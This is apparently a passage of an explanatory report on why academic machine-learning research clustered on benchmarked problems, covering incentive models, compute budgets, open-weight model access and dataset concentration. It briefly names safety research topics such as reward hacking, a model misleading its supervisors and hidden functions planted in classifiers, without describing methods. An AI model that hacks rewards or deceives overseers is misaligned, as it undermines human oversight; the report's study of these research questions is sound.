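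Students respond to rewards independently of their supervisors, at least when doing so takes little effort. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed new authors who started out with at least three first-author papers on language processing. The share who published mostly at general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS rose from 5 per cent in 2019 to 21 per cent in 2024, and the shift remained when he controlled for where their supervisors preferred to publish. By comparing similar papers, he estimated that a language paper at a general conference receives 75 to 118 per cent more citations than it would have received at a language conference. Some of that gain may come from quality differences that the comparison missed.

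But Jurgens also found that the movement came more from researchers sending the same kind of work to different venues than from researchers changing topics. Sending a paper to a different conference takes a student almost no extra time, whereas starting on a new problem may take a year or more.

### A four-year plan in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much that extra time can matter. Suppose a student has 48 months for research and wants at least two lead-author papers. Each project yields one paper, which the student may submit up to three times. Resubmissions don't delay the next project.

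A project on a benchmarked problem takes 8 months, and its paper has a 30 per cent chance of acceptance at each submission. A project on an unmeasured problem takes 16 months, because the student has to define the problem and build a way to test solutions before trying any. Its paper has a 15 per cent chance at each submission, because it lacks the comparison that the NLP researchers at Waterloo said reviewers expect. A student can foresee these lower odds when planning a project.

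The student completes 48 ÷ 8 = 6 projects on benchmarked problems. All three submissions of a paper fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so each project has a 65.7 per cent chance of ending in a published paper. The chance of no papers is 0.343⁶, or 0.0016. The chance of exactly one is 6 × 0.657 × 0.343⁵, or 0.0187, since any of the six projects could be the successful one. The chance of at least two is therefore 1 − 0.0016 − 0.0187, or 98 per cent.

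On unmeasured problems the student completes 48 ÷ 16 = 3 projects. The chance that all three submissions of a project fail is 0.85³ = 0.614, so each project has a 38.6 per cent chance of success. The chance of exactly two successes is 3 × 0.386² × 0.614 = 0.274, and the chance of three is 0.386³ = 0.057, so the student has a 33 per cent chance of at least two.

The table adds plans that change one assumption at a time, and a plan that mixes the two kinds of project.

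| Plan | Projects in 48 months | Chance per submission | Chance per project | Chance of at least two papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarked | 6 | 30% | 65.7% | 98% |
| Unmeasured | 3 | 15% | 38.6% | 33% |
| Unmeasured, but only 8 months each | 6 | 15% | 38.6% | 74% |
| Unmeasured, but 30% per submission | 3 | 30% | 65.7% | 73% |
| One unmeasured, four benchmarked | 5 | 15% or 30% | 38.6% or 65.7% | 92% |

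Shorter projects or a higher acceptance rate would each lift the unmeasured plan by about 40 percentage points, but neither alone would bring it level with the benchmarked plan. If projects still took 16 months, reaching 98 per cent would require an unmeasured paper to have a 56 per cent chance of acceptance at each submission, more than twice the acceptance rate at NeurIPS in 2025.

The calculation favours slow projects in one respect, because it counts papers whose reviews end after the 48 months. If each round of review takes four months and only decisions within the 48 months count, the last benchmarked project finishes too late to be submitted, and the one before it has time for two submissions. The chance of two papers falls only from 98 to 93 per cent. On the unmeasured plan, the third project can no longer count, so both of the others must succeed, and the chance drops from 33 to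 15 per cent.

A student who wants the eight papers typical of future professors would need about twelve benchmarked projects on average, which would take about four years at four months each. At the rates for problems without benchmarks, the same eight papers would take about 21 projects and nearly 28 years.

The example's weakest inputs are its acceptance rates, because the studies of ICLR and NeurIPS reviews did not sort papers by whether their problem had a benchmark. The example also treats the three submissions of a paper as independent draws. Raffel suspects that papers fall into three groups: poor ones that any competent committee would reject, outstanding ones that would always get in, and a "messy middle" where the decision is close to a coin flip. Resubmitting helps only the middle group, so the example overstates how much it helps a weak paper. He concludes that a researcher who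 wants as many acceptances as possible should write many middling papers and keep resubmitting them. That strategy requires short projects that reliably finish, which favours benchmarked problems even if reviewers treat other problems fairly.

The mixed plan poses a problem for this explanation. A student who spends a third of the time on one unmeasured project still has a 92 per cent chance of two papers, so if students wanted only a median record, many of them could have taken on such a project.

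### When pay follows one task of two

Economists have a standard account of why people may neglect even a task they are able to do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

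In the simplest version of the model, a worker spends *m* hours on a measured task and *u* hours on an unmeasured one. The personal cost of working, C, depends only on the total, *m* + *u*, and rises faster as the total grows. The worker receives a fixed salary *s* and a bonus *b* for each hour's worth of measured output. Leaving out uncertainty, the worker's gain is

*s* + *b* × *m* − C(*m* + *u*).

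If the worker moves one hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one, total hours and effort stay the same, but pay rises by *b*. The same is true of each further hour, so for any positive bonus, however small, the worker gains by moving all their time to the measured task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people are content to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, which makes the effect of a small bonus more striking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost to a worker of working a total of *T* hours a week is (*T* − 40)² ÷ 20. One more hour then costs about (*T* − 40) ÷ 10, which is zero at 40 hours. Without a bonus, the worker does 40 hours and is willing to divide them as the employer likes, perhaps 20 on each of two tasks. With a bonus of 0.1 an hour on the measured task, the worker continues until an extra hour costs 0.1, at 41 hours, and spends all 41 on that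 task. The employer gains one hour of work in total but loses all 20 hours on the unmeasured task.

If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed salary and no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a contractor paid a bonus for punctuality would spend no time on either.

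The complete collapse of the unmeasured task depends on the assumption that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. In the more general version, the cost depends on the two tasks separately. As long as the worker does some of both, the worker sets the cost of the next measured hour equal to *b* and the cost of the next unmeasured hour equal to zero. Differentiating these two conditions gives the effect of the bonus on unmeasured work:

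d*u*/d*b* = −C_mu ÷ (C_mm × C_uu − C_mu²).

Here C_mm and C_uu measure how quickly each task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it, and C_mu measures how much an hour on one task raises the cost of the next hour on the other. The denominator is always positive under the model's assumptions, so the sign depends on C_mu. If the tasks compete for the same time and energy, C_mu is positive and the bonus reduces unmeasured work, though not necessarily to zero. If doing one task makes the other easier, C_mu is negative and the bonus increases both. This could happen in machine learning, because a student who has run hundreds of benchmark experiments knows how to build a test that other people can use.

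The simple version leaves out that students may also care which problem they work on. Such interest can keep them on an unmeasured problem when incentives are weak, but not when they are strong. Suppose the invented worker values the first weekly hour on the unmeasured problem at 2 for interest alone, and each further hour at 0.1 less than the one before. The worker stays with the problem until the next hour is worth no more than the bonus, which means 20 hours a week with no bonus, 10 with a bonus of 1 and none with a bonus of 2.

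### Rewards that no single employer sets

In the model, one employer sets the bonus and can remove it on seeing the damage. No one can do this in academic machine learning, because admissions committees, reviewers, fellowship panels, hiring committees and company recruiters each supply part of the reward for publishing. If a department stopped counting papers, its students would know that the job market still counted them. In the simplest version of the model, the remaining reward would draw just as much effort away from unmeasured problems. If students had some interest in those problems, the reform would help a little.

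Doctoral students are also rewarded on a different schedule from the one Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind. They thought their model best suited to pay that rises steadily with output over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A doctoral student works for five years towards a few large prizes, such as a first job, that go to people above some unannounced threshold. Conferences also accept some papers on unmeasured problems, so that work can be rewarded too, though with worse odds. The worked example is closer to a student's position in this respect, and it predicts a tilt towards benchmarks, whereas the strict model predicts that students would abandon unmeasured problems entirely.

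Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer should give easily measured and poorly measured tasks to different people, and offer strong incentives only to those whose work is easy to measure. Tenure works somewhat like the weak incentives they suggest for everyone else, since it gives a professor a secure salary with few conditions. But machine learning professors carry out much of their research through students, who lack that security. A tenured professor who wanted to study reward hacking in 2017 would still have needed a student willing to risk part of a doctorate on it.

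A set of rewards can persist even if nobody wants it. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model a community in which authors choose between work aimed at acceptance and exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick signals of merit. To illustrate the authors' choice with invented numbers, suppose an accepted paper is worth 10 points, and the effort of writing subtracts 2 points for a safe paper and 3 for an exploratory one. Careful reviewers accept 25 per cent of safe papers and 40 per cent of exploratory ones, while hurried reviewers accept 35 and 15 per cent. If every reviewer is careful, the exploratory paper has an expected gain of 1.0, against 0.5 for the safe one. Once more than one review in seven is hurried, the safe paper has the higher expected gain, even if most reviewers are still careful and favour exploratory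 work.

Quick, safe projects can also increase the number of submissions, which leaves reviewers less time for each and makes hurried reviews more common. In a model by Liu and colleagues, a research community can settle into either of two stable patterns, one careful and exploratory and the other hurried and safe, depending partly on where it starts. Authors and reviewers have little reason to leave the hurried pattern alone, since exploratory work means fewer papers and careful reviewing takes more time. The model's inputs are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues wrote mainly about AI tools that produce and review papers, which did not exist in this form before 2021. Their work shows that a field could get stuck in the hurried pattern, but not that machine learning did.

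### Habits that spread without a plan

These accounts assume that students respond to rewards. Smaldino and McElreath argue that research habits can change even if nobody responds to rewards, through a process like natural selection. Laboratories differ in how they work, those that publish more place more of their students in academic jobs, and these students use the methods they learned in their own laboratories. Habits that lead to more publications then become common, whether or not they produce good science.

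They tested the logic by simulating 100 laboratories that investigate hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Careful laboratories work more slowly. At the start, each laboratory is fairly careful. It detects 80 per cent of true effects, wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false hypotheses, and begins a new study in about 63 per cent of rounds. A laboratory that takes the least possible care also detects 80 per cent of true effects, but it confirms 67 per cent of false hypotheses and begins a study in every round. Journals in the simulation publish every positive new finding and no negative ones. The careful laboratory therefore publishes about 0.08 papers a round and the careless one 0.68, nearly nine times as many. About 36 per cent of the careful laboratory's published findings are false, against 88 per cent of the careless one's.

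In each round of the simulation, an old laboratory closes and a successful one founds a new laboratory that copies its methods with small random changes. Each of the 50 runs lasted a million rounds. The laboratories became steadily less careful, although no simulated scientist cheated or planned anything. Frequent replication slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when replications made up half of all studies.

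Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, checked the result by having a programmer rebuild the simulation from its written description without looking at the original code. Four of the five main figures matched. The fifth differed because of a programming error in the original. In the corrected version, laboratories turned almost entirely to repeating earlier studies for a time, because the simulated journals always published such work. They went back to new findings once careless methods had made those more rewarding. The original conclusion survived. The episode also suggests that selection spreads whatever kind of work is easiest to publish at the time, whether or not it is novel.

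Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open Science and Modified Funding Lotteries Can Impede the Natural Selection of Bad Science*, state that the natural selection of bad science requires only bottlenecks in hiring and promotion and measures of success that people can exploit. It does not require a single employer, and in that respect it fits academic machine learning better than the multitask model does.

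The simulation varies how carefully laboratories work but not which problems they choose. Extending it to problems is reasonable, because students inherit topics from supervisors at least as readily as methods. Supervisors whose students published often on benchmarked problems would place more of them as professors, and those professors would train the next students on similar problems. But each academic generation lasts at least ten years, because a doctorate takes five or six years and a new professor's first student needs as long again. Deep learning took over image recognition around 2012, less than one generation before 2020. Inheritance could have shaped speech and translation research, where shared tests date from the 1980s. In newer areas, laboratories would have had to copy successful rivals directly, which Smaldino and McElreath also mention as a way for methods to spread.

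### Reasons to leave a crowded benchmark

Benchmarked problems may become less attractive as more people work on them, though the argument so far assumes they don't. If 20 equally good teams are working on the same benchmark, each has a one in 20 chance of producing the best score. Reviewers may also say that another method for a familiar benchmark lacks novelty, which is the criticism most closely associated with low ratings at ICLR.

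Only severe crowding would reverse the result of the worked example, though. If a benchmarked paper's chance of acceptance falls from 30 to 15 per cent per submission, the student still has a 74 per cent chance of two papers, because short projects allow more attempts. The benchmarked plan keeps its advantage over the unmeasured one until the chance per submission falls to about 7 per cent. Crowding hurts most when it also lengthens projects, for instance when a competitive score takes more computing than a university can afford.

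Some students deliberately look for gaps. Many people go into research because they enjoy new questions, and the rare paper that opens up a topic can be heavily cited. Of the papers at twelve large AI conferences in 2016, the most cited 1 per cent had collected about half of all citations by 2022, and the bottom half about 3 per cent. A student who cannot realistically publish eight papers may do better to attempt one that people remember. But success is unlikely. Raffel describes outstanding papers as hard, slow and probably rare, and a student who fails has little to show for the time.

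Hiring may also disadvantage students whose research problem lies between fields. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025) examined 32,977 new professors across many subjects who started between 2005 and 2018. Forty per cent had trained at a university in the top tenth for their subfield, but only 13 per cent found a first job at one, and those with more interdisciplinary doctorates found it harder to do so. Several of the safety problems on the 2016 list border on economics or philosophy, so a student who drew on those fields might have faced the same difficulty.

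Perhaps the best way out of a crowded area is to build the next benchmark, because later papers that use it will cite it. Jia Deng was first author of the 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet while he was a doctoral student at Princeton, where he later became a professor. Dan Hendrycks led the work on the MMLU knowledge test and on "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Both careers show that a student can benefit from finding a way to measure an unmeasured problem. But they are among the greatest successes of this kind, and nobody has counted the students who built a test that no one else adopted. Rogers and Augenstein complain that reviewers routinely reject papers for contributing only a dataset, which suggests there were many such students.

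This route also works better for problems with a ready source of correct answers. Deng's team could ask people what was in a photograph, and Hendrycks's team could take exam questions with known answers. A student working on scalable oversight had no such source and would probably have spent much of the 16 months looking for a substitute.

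## What academic computing budgets allow

The worked example gave a benchmarked project eight months, which assumes that the student has enough compute (processor time) to finish the experiments. Researchers train most neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and a doctoral student usually has a handful of them at most. That is plenty for a small benchmark but far too little for one where scores rise mainly with model size. A student can't afford the compute to get the best score on such a benchmark, even if a reviewer expects it.

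### Small benchmarks and large models

CIFAR-10, a standard image recognition benchmark, has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, so it takes up less than 200 megabytes. Readers can compare a student's score on it directly with one from Google. If a student tries 30 versions of a method, training each three times to see how much the score varies by chance, and each run takes four hours on one GPU, the 90 runs take 15 days.

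The same plan is impractical for even a modest language model. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured how long it would take to train well-known models from scratch on the kind of hardware that universities own. Training Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), takes 18 days on four A100s, data-centre GPUs that cost about $19,000 each in 2024. Ninety runs would take almost four and a half years. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has 175 times as many parameters as Pythia-1B.

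Scarce compute therefore affects which benchmarks academics choose. A small fixed test is one of the few places where a student can compete with a company on equal terms, and much academic work on adversarial robustness used one, CIFAR-10. In language modelling, the demand for the best score discourages academics. Karl and colleagues argue that by rewarding such scores the field makes unequal resources "a gatekeeper to publications", although they add that there are many ways to publish without much computing. One of the researchers interviewed at Waterloo faced similar pressure when reviewers asked for a larger model.

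### How the gap opened

In 2012 a team that trained its network on GPUs won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin, which few researchers had expected. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used this surprise as a natural experiment. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, some on AI and some on subjects that deep learning had barely affected, such as software engineering. They used the conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each type of institution would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off, and compared the estimates with the actual numbers.

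Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than Ahmed and Wahed estimated they would have without deep learning, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer. The method assumes that AI conferences would otherwise have developed like the rest of computer science. It also can't separate the effect of compute from that of everything else deep learning made valuable, such as private data and experienced staff. Firms hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Ahmed and Wahed's evidence for compute in particular is less direct, because it comes from the words each group used in its papers.

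These figures do little to explain why leading departments neglected safety, since those departments gained almost as much as the companies did. They include Stanford and Berkeley, two of the institutions behind "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But even the best universities lost their place in building the largest models.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) tracks the academic share of large-scale models in a dataset of 650 notable models. It counts a model as large-scale if the compute used to train it was in the top quarter among its contemporaries. Academic laboratories produced around 65 per cent of large-scale models in the early 2010s and around 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one. The rest came from collaborations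 and other organisations.

Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware behind papers at NeurIPS 2021 and found that teams with an industry author reported machines about five times as powerful as other teams did. This figure is rough, because they describe the sample as 2,333 papers in one place and 519 in another, of which only 109 gave enough detail to estimate the compute.

Academics responded partly by changing subject. Across the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021, a 10 per cent rise in words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts went with a 1.73 per cent fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. In language modelling the fall was 2.76 per cent. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academics may also avoid such areas by choice, because small improvements in a well-explored area benefit companies more than scientists. Other academics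 turned to models that companies had made free to download. After Google released BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3 per cent of the conference.

### University hardware from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions, about 60 per cent of them doctoral students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some better-off respondents could use eight to 16 for days or four for weeks. Eighty-five per cent had no budget for renting computers from cloud companies. Reserving a machine with eight A100 GPUs from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, while buying one cost less than $200,000. At 41 per cent of respondents' institutions, researchers couldn't link several machines to train one model. Only 17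 per cent of respondents trained language or vision models from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identified 5,889 papers on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks, among those that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 2 per cent to 35 per cent over that period. The median paper used four GPUs. In the study's wider collection, academics were the senior authors of 4,851 papers, against 1,425 for people in industry. Most research on large models therefore still came from universities, though it mostly studied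 or adapted existing models and seldom trained new ones.

Hao and colleagues also looked at 613 foundation-model papers that were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. These used somewhat fewer GPUs on average than the accepted papers, but the two distributions were very similar. So among researchers who got as far as submitting, a lack of GPUs didn't obviously decide whose papers were accepted. But only about one paper in six reported its number of GPUs, and 46 per cent of the first authors Hao and colleagues asked said they had used more than their paper stated.

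*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) has the newest figures, based on hardware details from 13,921 papers at the main language-processing conferences. Among papers that reported enough to calculate it, the median peak speed of the hardware rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, roughly that of four A100s. Only 11.7 per cent of the 2025 papers with a stated GPU count used nine or more. Papers in the top fifth by hardware between 2020 and 2023 accounted for more than 80 per cent of all reported computing power but at most 32 per cent of citations. They were more likely than other papers to be among the most cited tenth (14.5 per cent against 9.1 per cent), but a research group could still attract attention with less hardware.

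Training compute for companies' largest models has grown much faster than university hardware. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the compute used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months, which would be a 4,000-fold increase over five years. The median language-processing paper's hardware became about 14 times faster between 2020 and 2025. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because training compute also depends on how long training lasts, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. In 2024 industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, identified none that originated in academia.

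Governments have begun to provide shared machines. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million in September 2026 for a centre to run NAIRR, but according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, Congress had not yet made it permanent. In August, NSF announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional computing hubs. NSF's money will pay for coordination, staff development and training, while states, universities, philanthropists and companies pool resources for the machines.

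Schemes like these may mostly help universities that already do well. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023 researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of users of national computing resources and received roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Provision outside the United States varies. A Swiss respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues about a national initiative that would give Swiss universities 10,000 H100 GPUs, the generation after the A100. Australian universities averaged 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

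National supercomputers did not give academics as much compute as industry before 2021 either. At the time of Besiroglu and colleagues' study, the largest language-type model trained by an academic team was ProtT5-XXL, a 2020 model of protein sequences. Its developers used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but training it took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for industry's largest model.

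### When academics could study large language models

Researchers can study a large model without training it themselves. They can send questions to a model that a company runs, or download a model's trained parameters, often called weights, and run it locally. Sending questions shows how the model behaves, but only someone who has the weights can trace how it produces an answer, change its parts or retrain it without the company's help.

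The table lists some of the main releases. The memory column gives only the space needed to hold the model, at two bytes per parameter, a common format.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Memory | Access for academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | GPT-2, largest version | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | Download |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 350 GB | Questions only, by application |
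| June 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | 12 GB | Download |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | 350 GB | Weights, by application |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | 352 GB | Download |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | 7 to 65 billion | 14 to 130 GB | Weights, by application |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 7 to 70 billion | 14 to 140 GB | Download |

EleutherAI, which made GPT-J, began as a group of volunteers, and BigScience, which made BLOOM, was an international collaboration with support from French public computing. GPT-J fits on a desktop GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. BLOOM needs five A100s just to load, even with 80 gigabytes on each, and the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use only four GPUs. Meta's smaller models suited university hardware far better, and Hao and colleagues found that Llama was the most used family of models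 in the papers they studied.

In late 2019 Google released T5, a model with up to 11 billion parameters, for anyone to download. But Google had trained T5 mainly to fill gaps in passages and then to perform particular tasks, whereas GPT-3 could attempt a new task from an instruction or a few examples in its input. For about two years, academics who wanted to study that ability in a model of comparable size needed OpenAI's permission.

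The delay is much shorter now. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. The delay is longer for a typical university group, because the strongest open-weight models are too large for its machines. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, holding them takes 13 A100s. A group can pay a hosting company to run such a model, but then it may again be limited to sending the model questions.

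### Safety problems within reach and out of reach

Before about 2021, academics could not have studied some safety problems even if reviewers had not favoured benchmark results. A student needed a highly capable language model to find out whether such a model misleads the people who supervise it, or how it represents a falsehood internally. The student could not have trained one, could question GPT-3 only from 2020 and only with permission, and could not inspect a model of its size until 2022. Smaller models were a poor substitute for some purposes. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the larger versions were better at picking up a task from examples in the input, so the smaller ones were less useful for studying that ability.

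This covers only part of the safety agenda, and many other studies were cheap to run. The AI Safety Gridworlds need no large model. Skalse and colleagues' 2022 formal definition of reward hacking was mathematics, so a shortage of GPUs would not have stopped anyone from writing it in 2016. Students could download BERT from 2018 and the largest GPT-2 from late 2019, and either runs on a single ordinary GPU. They could also hide functions in small image classifiers and test ways of finding them, a contest that Hendrycks and colleagues later proposed.

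Work by Khandelwal and colleagues gives some support to the view that academics could have done more with small models. Pythia-1B was originally trained on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal's team cut this to 72 GPU-days by searching for the fastest settings, and concluded that motivated academic groups can train models with billions of parameters. But they used the hardware and software of 2024, and the same run would have been much harder a few years earlier. One A100 GPU has a peak speed of about 310 trillion operations a second, while the median among 2020 language-processing papers that reported their hardware was about 91 trillion. If training time scaled with peak speed, a group with that median hardware would have needed about eight months to train Pythia-1B, even with the 2024 software. In 2020, small-model research therefore mostly meant studying models that somebody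 else had trained.

The strength of this reply depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. A definition or a way of measuring a problem may well carry over, and a researcher can test a method for finding hidden functions on a small network before anyone tries it on a large one. Scalable oversight is harder to study on small models, because nobody had trouble checking a small model's work in 2018. But a university could have afforded the Atari experiment on scalable oversight that Amodei and colleagues suggested.

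Scarce compute may have given academics a reason to work on safety problems that had no benchmark. A student who can't compete with Google on a language benchmark loses less by leaving it, and no company has already posted a score from a model a hundred times larger on a problem without a benchmark. Besiroglu and colleagues' figures show academics moving away from compute-heavy subfields and taking up BERT, so researchers did change course when costs rose. But BERT came with ready-made tests on which a student could publish within months, while a student who chose a safety problem such as side effects or oversight would still have had to build the test first.

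## Why research gathers around a few datasets

Ready-made tests such as those used to evaluate BERT become more useful as more people use them, because each published score gives later authors another result to compare with their own. A popular dataset therefore tends to keep gaining users, while it is hard to get researchers to start using a new one.

### How a dataset keeps its lead

Suppose the student from the invented example has collected a better set of animal photographs, with more species and fewer wrong labels. On the old set, the student can compare the new method with three baselines by copying their scores from earlier papers. Nobody has scores on the new set, so the student must find or rewrite the code for all three baselines and tune each one. If tuning one method takes 90 runs of four hours, as in the CIFAR-10 example, tuning all three takes 45 days on one GPU.

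Reviewers also have a good reason to prefer the old dataset, because they can't see whether the student tuned the rival methods as carefully as the new one. *Are We Learning Yet?*, by Liao, Taori and colleagues, drew on 107 survey papers about evaluation and found weak baselines in many areas of machine learning. In recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, a well-tuned older technique outperformed all the newer methods. Scores that the rival methods' own developers published are safer to compare against, since those developers had every reason to make them high.

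The student will therefore probably report results on the old dataset, perhaps alongside the new one. The old dataset then has another citation and another baseline for the next author to match.

Reviewers also enforce the habit directly. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) write that every researcher eventually faces the objection that "the method was not evaluated on X or Y dataset". The group, all at Google or DeepMind, checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to language models like BERT, and found that all of them reported scores on GLUE, a collection of eight language tasks from 2018.

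Researchers also accumulate know-how about a popular test. On GLUE, they learned that a model did much better on some of the smaller tasks if it first trained on one of the larger ones, and later papers adopted this method. They also reuse each other's code, settings and trained parameters. A new kind of method that can't use any of this starts at a disadvantage, even if the idea is better.

Websites that host datasets make the popular ones even easier to choose. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) gives the example of diabetes records from the Pima, a Native American people. Anyone can download them from the UCI repository, a long-established online collection of datasets, and researchers have used them thousands of times as a toy problem.

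Chance partly determines which datasets attract early users. Dehghani and colleagues compare early uptake to a post going viral on social media, and note that one influential paper can revive a neglected test. Interest fades when models match human scores or progress stalls, but researchers then often publish a harder version that keeps people working on the same problem, as they did with ImageNet and with SQuAD, a reading comprehension test.

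### How concentrated dataset use has become

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured this concentration in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, using data from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued machine learning papers, datasets and scores. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one.

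In an invented example, papers use a task's five datasets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times, an average of 20. The ten pairs of datasets differ by 24 uses on average. The coefficient is this difference divided by twice the average use, or 24 ÷ 40 = 0.60.

By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task. The invented task's coefficient would have risen by about that much if its uses had started at 46, 25, 14, 10 and 5. Concentration was increasing, but not dramatically. The true level was probably higher than these figures, because Koch and colleagues dropped every dataset used only by its creators.

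Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks, even though they were not short of new ones. In the median task, 62.5 per cent of the datasets in use were made for that task, yet 57.8 per cent of papers used a borrowed one. In the median computer vision task, 71.9 per cent of papers did. Only 7.49 per cent of image generation papers tested their methods on data collected for image generation.

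In NLP, by contrast, researchers made more of their own datasets and borrowed far less (27.4 per cent in the median task). Their concentration on a few datasets also rose more slowly, although the size of that difference depended on the statistical model. Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to collect and label. The pattern is surprising given the Waterloo interviews, in which only the NLP researchers reported that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art. Researchers can evidently face strong pressure to compare scores without their whole field sharing a handful of tests.

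Dataset use was more concentrated among the institutions that introduced datasets than among the datasets within a typical task. Koch and colleagues assigned each dataset to the institution of its last author, usually the senior researcher. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses, and the Gini coefficient across institutions had risen above 0.80.

Since then, the number of new tests has grown greatly. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) counted 14,767 papers between January 2022 and August 2026 that introduced or updated ways of evaluating language models, or roughly 260 a month. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) found that model development spread to many more organisations while benchmark influence stayed concentrated. No more than two new model developers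 appeared in any year before 2021, but 95 appeared in 2023. Three countries produced 83 per cent of benchmarks, and the Gini coefficient for benchmark influence across institutions was 0.89.

The 0.89 is hard to compare with Koch and colleagues' figure because it measures something else. Cebrian and colleagues scored each benchmark by the logarithm of its citations, plus a smaller term for its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and divided the score equally among the institutions behind it. A benchmark built by a hundred institutions therefore adds a hundred tiny scores to the data, which pushes the coefficient up. The researchers also used a language model to identify each author's institution.

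*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of evaluation results, gives a different impression. Its largest source accounts for 3.53 per cent of all evaluation runs, and the 25 largest for about a quarter. The repository counts runs, though, and an uploaded run may never appear in a paper. Six of the best-known tests together make up 12 per cent of the runs. Their totals are almost identical, at about 4,600 each, which suggests that the runs came from one leaderboard.

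Cebrian and colleagues also simulated the growth of benchmarks and found that concentration fell when new ones arrived faster. The recent surge in new benchmarks may therefore have made research less concentrated on the old ones. Most of that surge came after 2021, too late to affect academics choosing problems between 2016 and 2020.

### What the choice of dataset decides

In the invented results table, the new method scores best on animal photographs and Baseline B scores best on street signs, so which method looks best depends on which test the field treats as standard. Dehghani and colleagues looked for the same effect in real benchmarks that average scores over several tasks.

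SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, has eight tasks. The average scores of about 55 models were recalculated for every possible selection of those tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four tasks, and six different models came first depending on the choice. The order of the top three changed with nearly every selection.

In the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score came first on none of the five individual tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. It won because it did fairly well on every task. They also list four rankings that each leave out one of the five tasks, and a different model came first in two of them.

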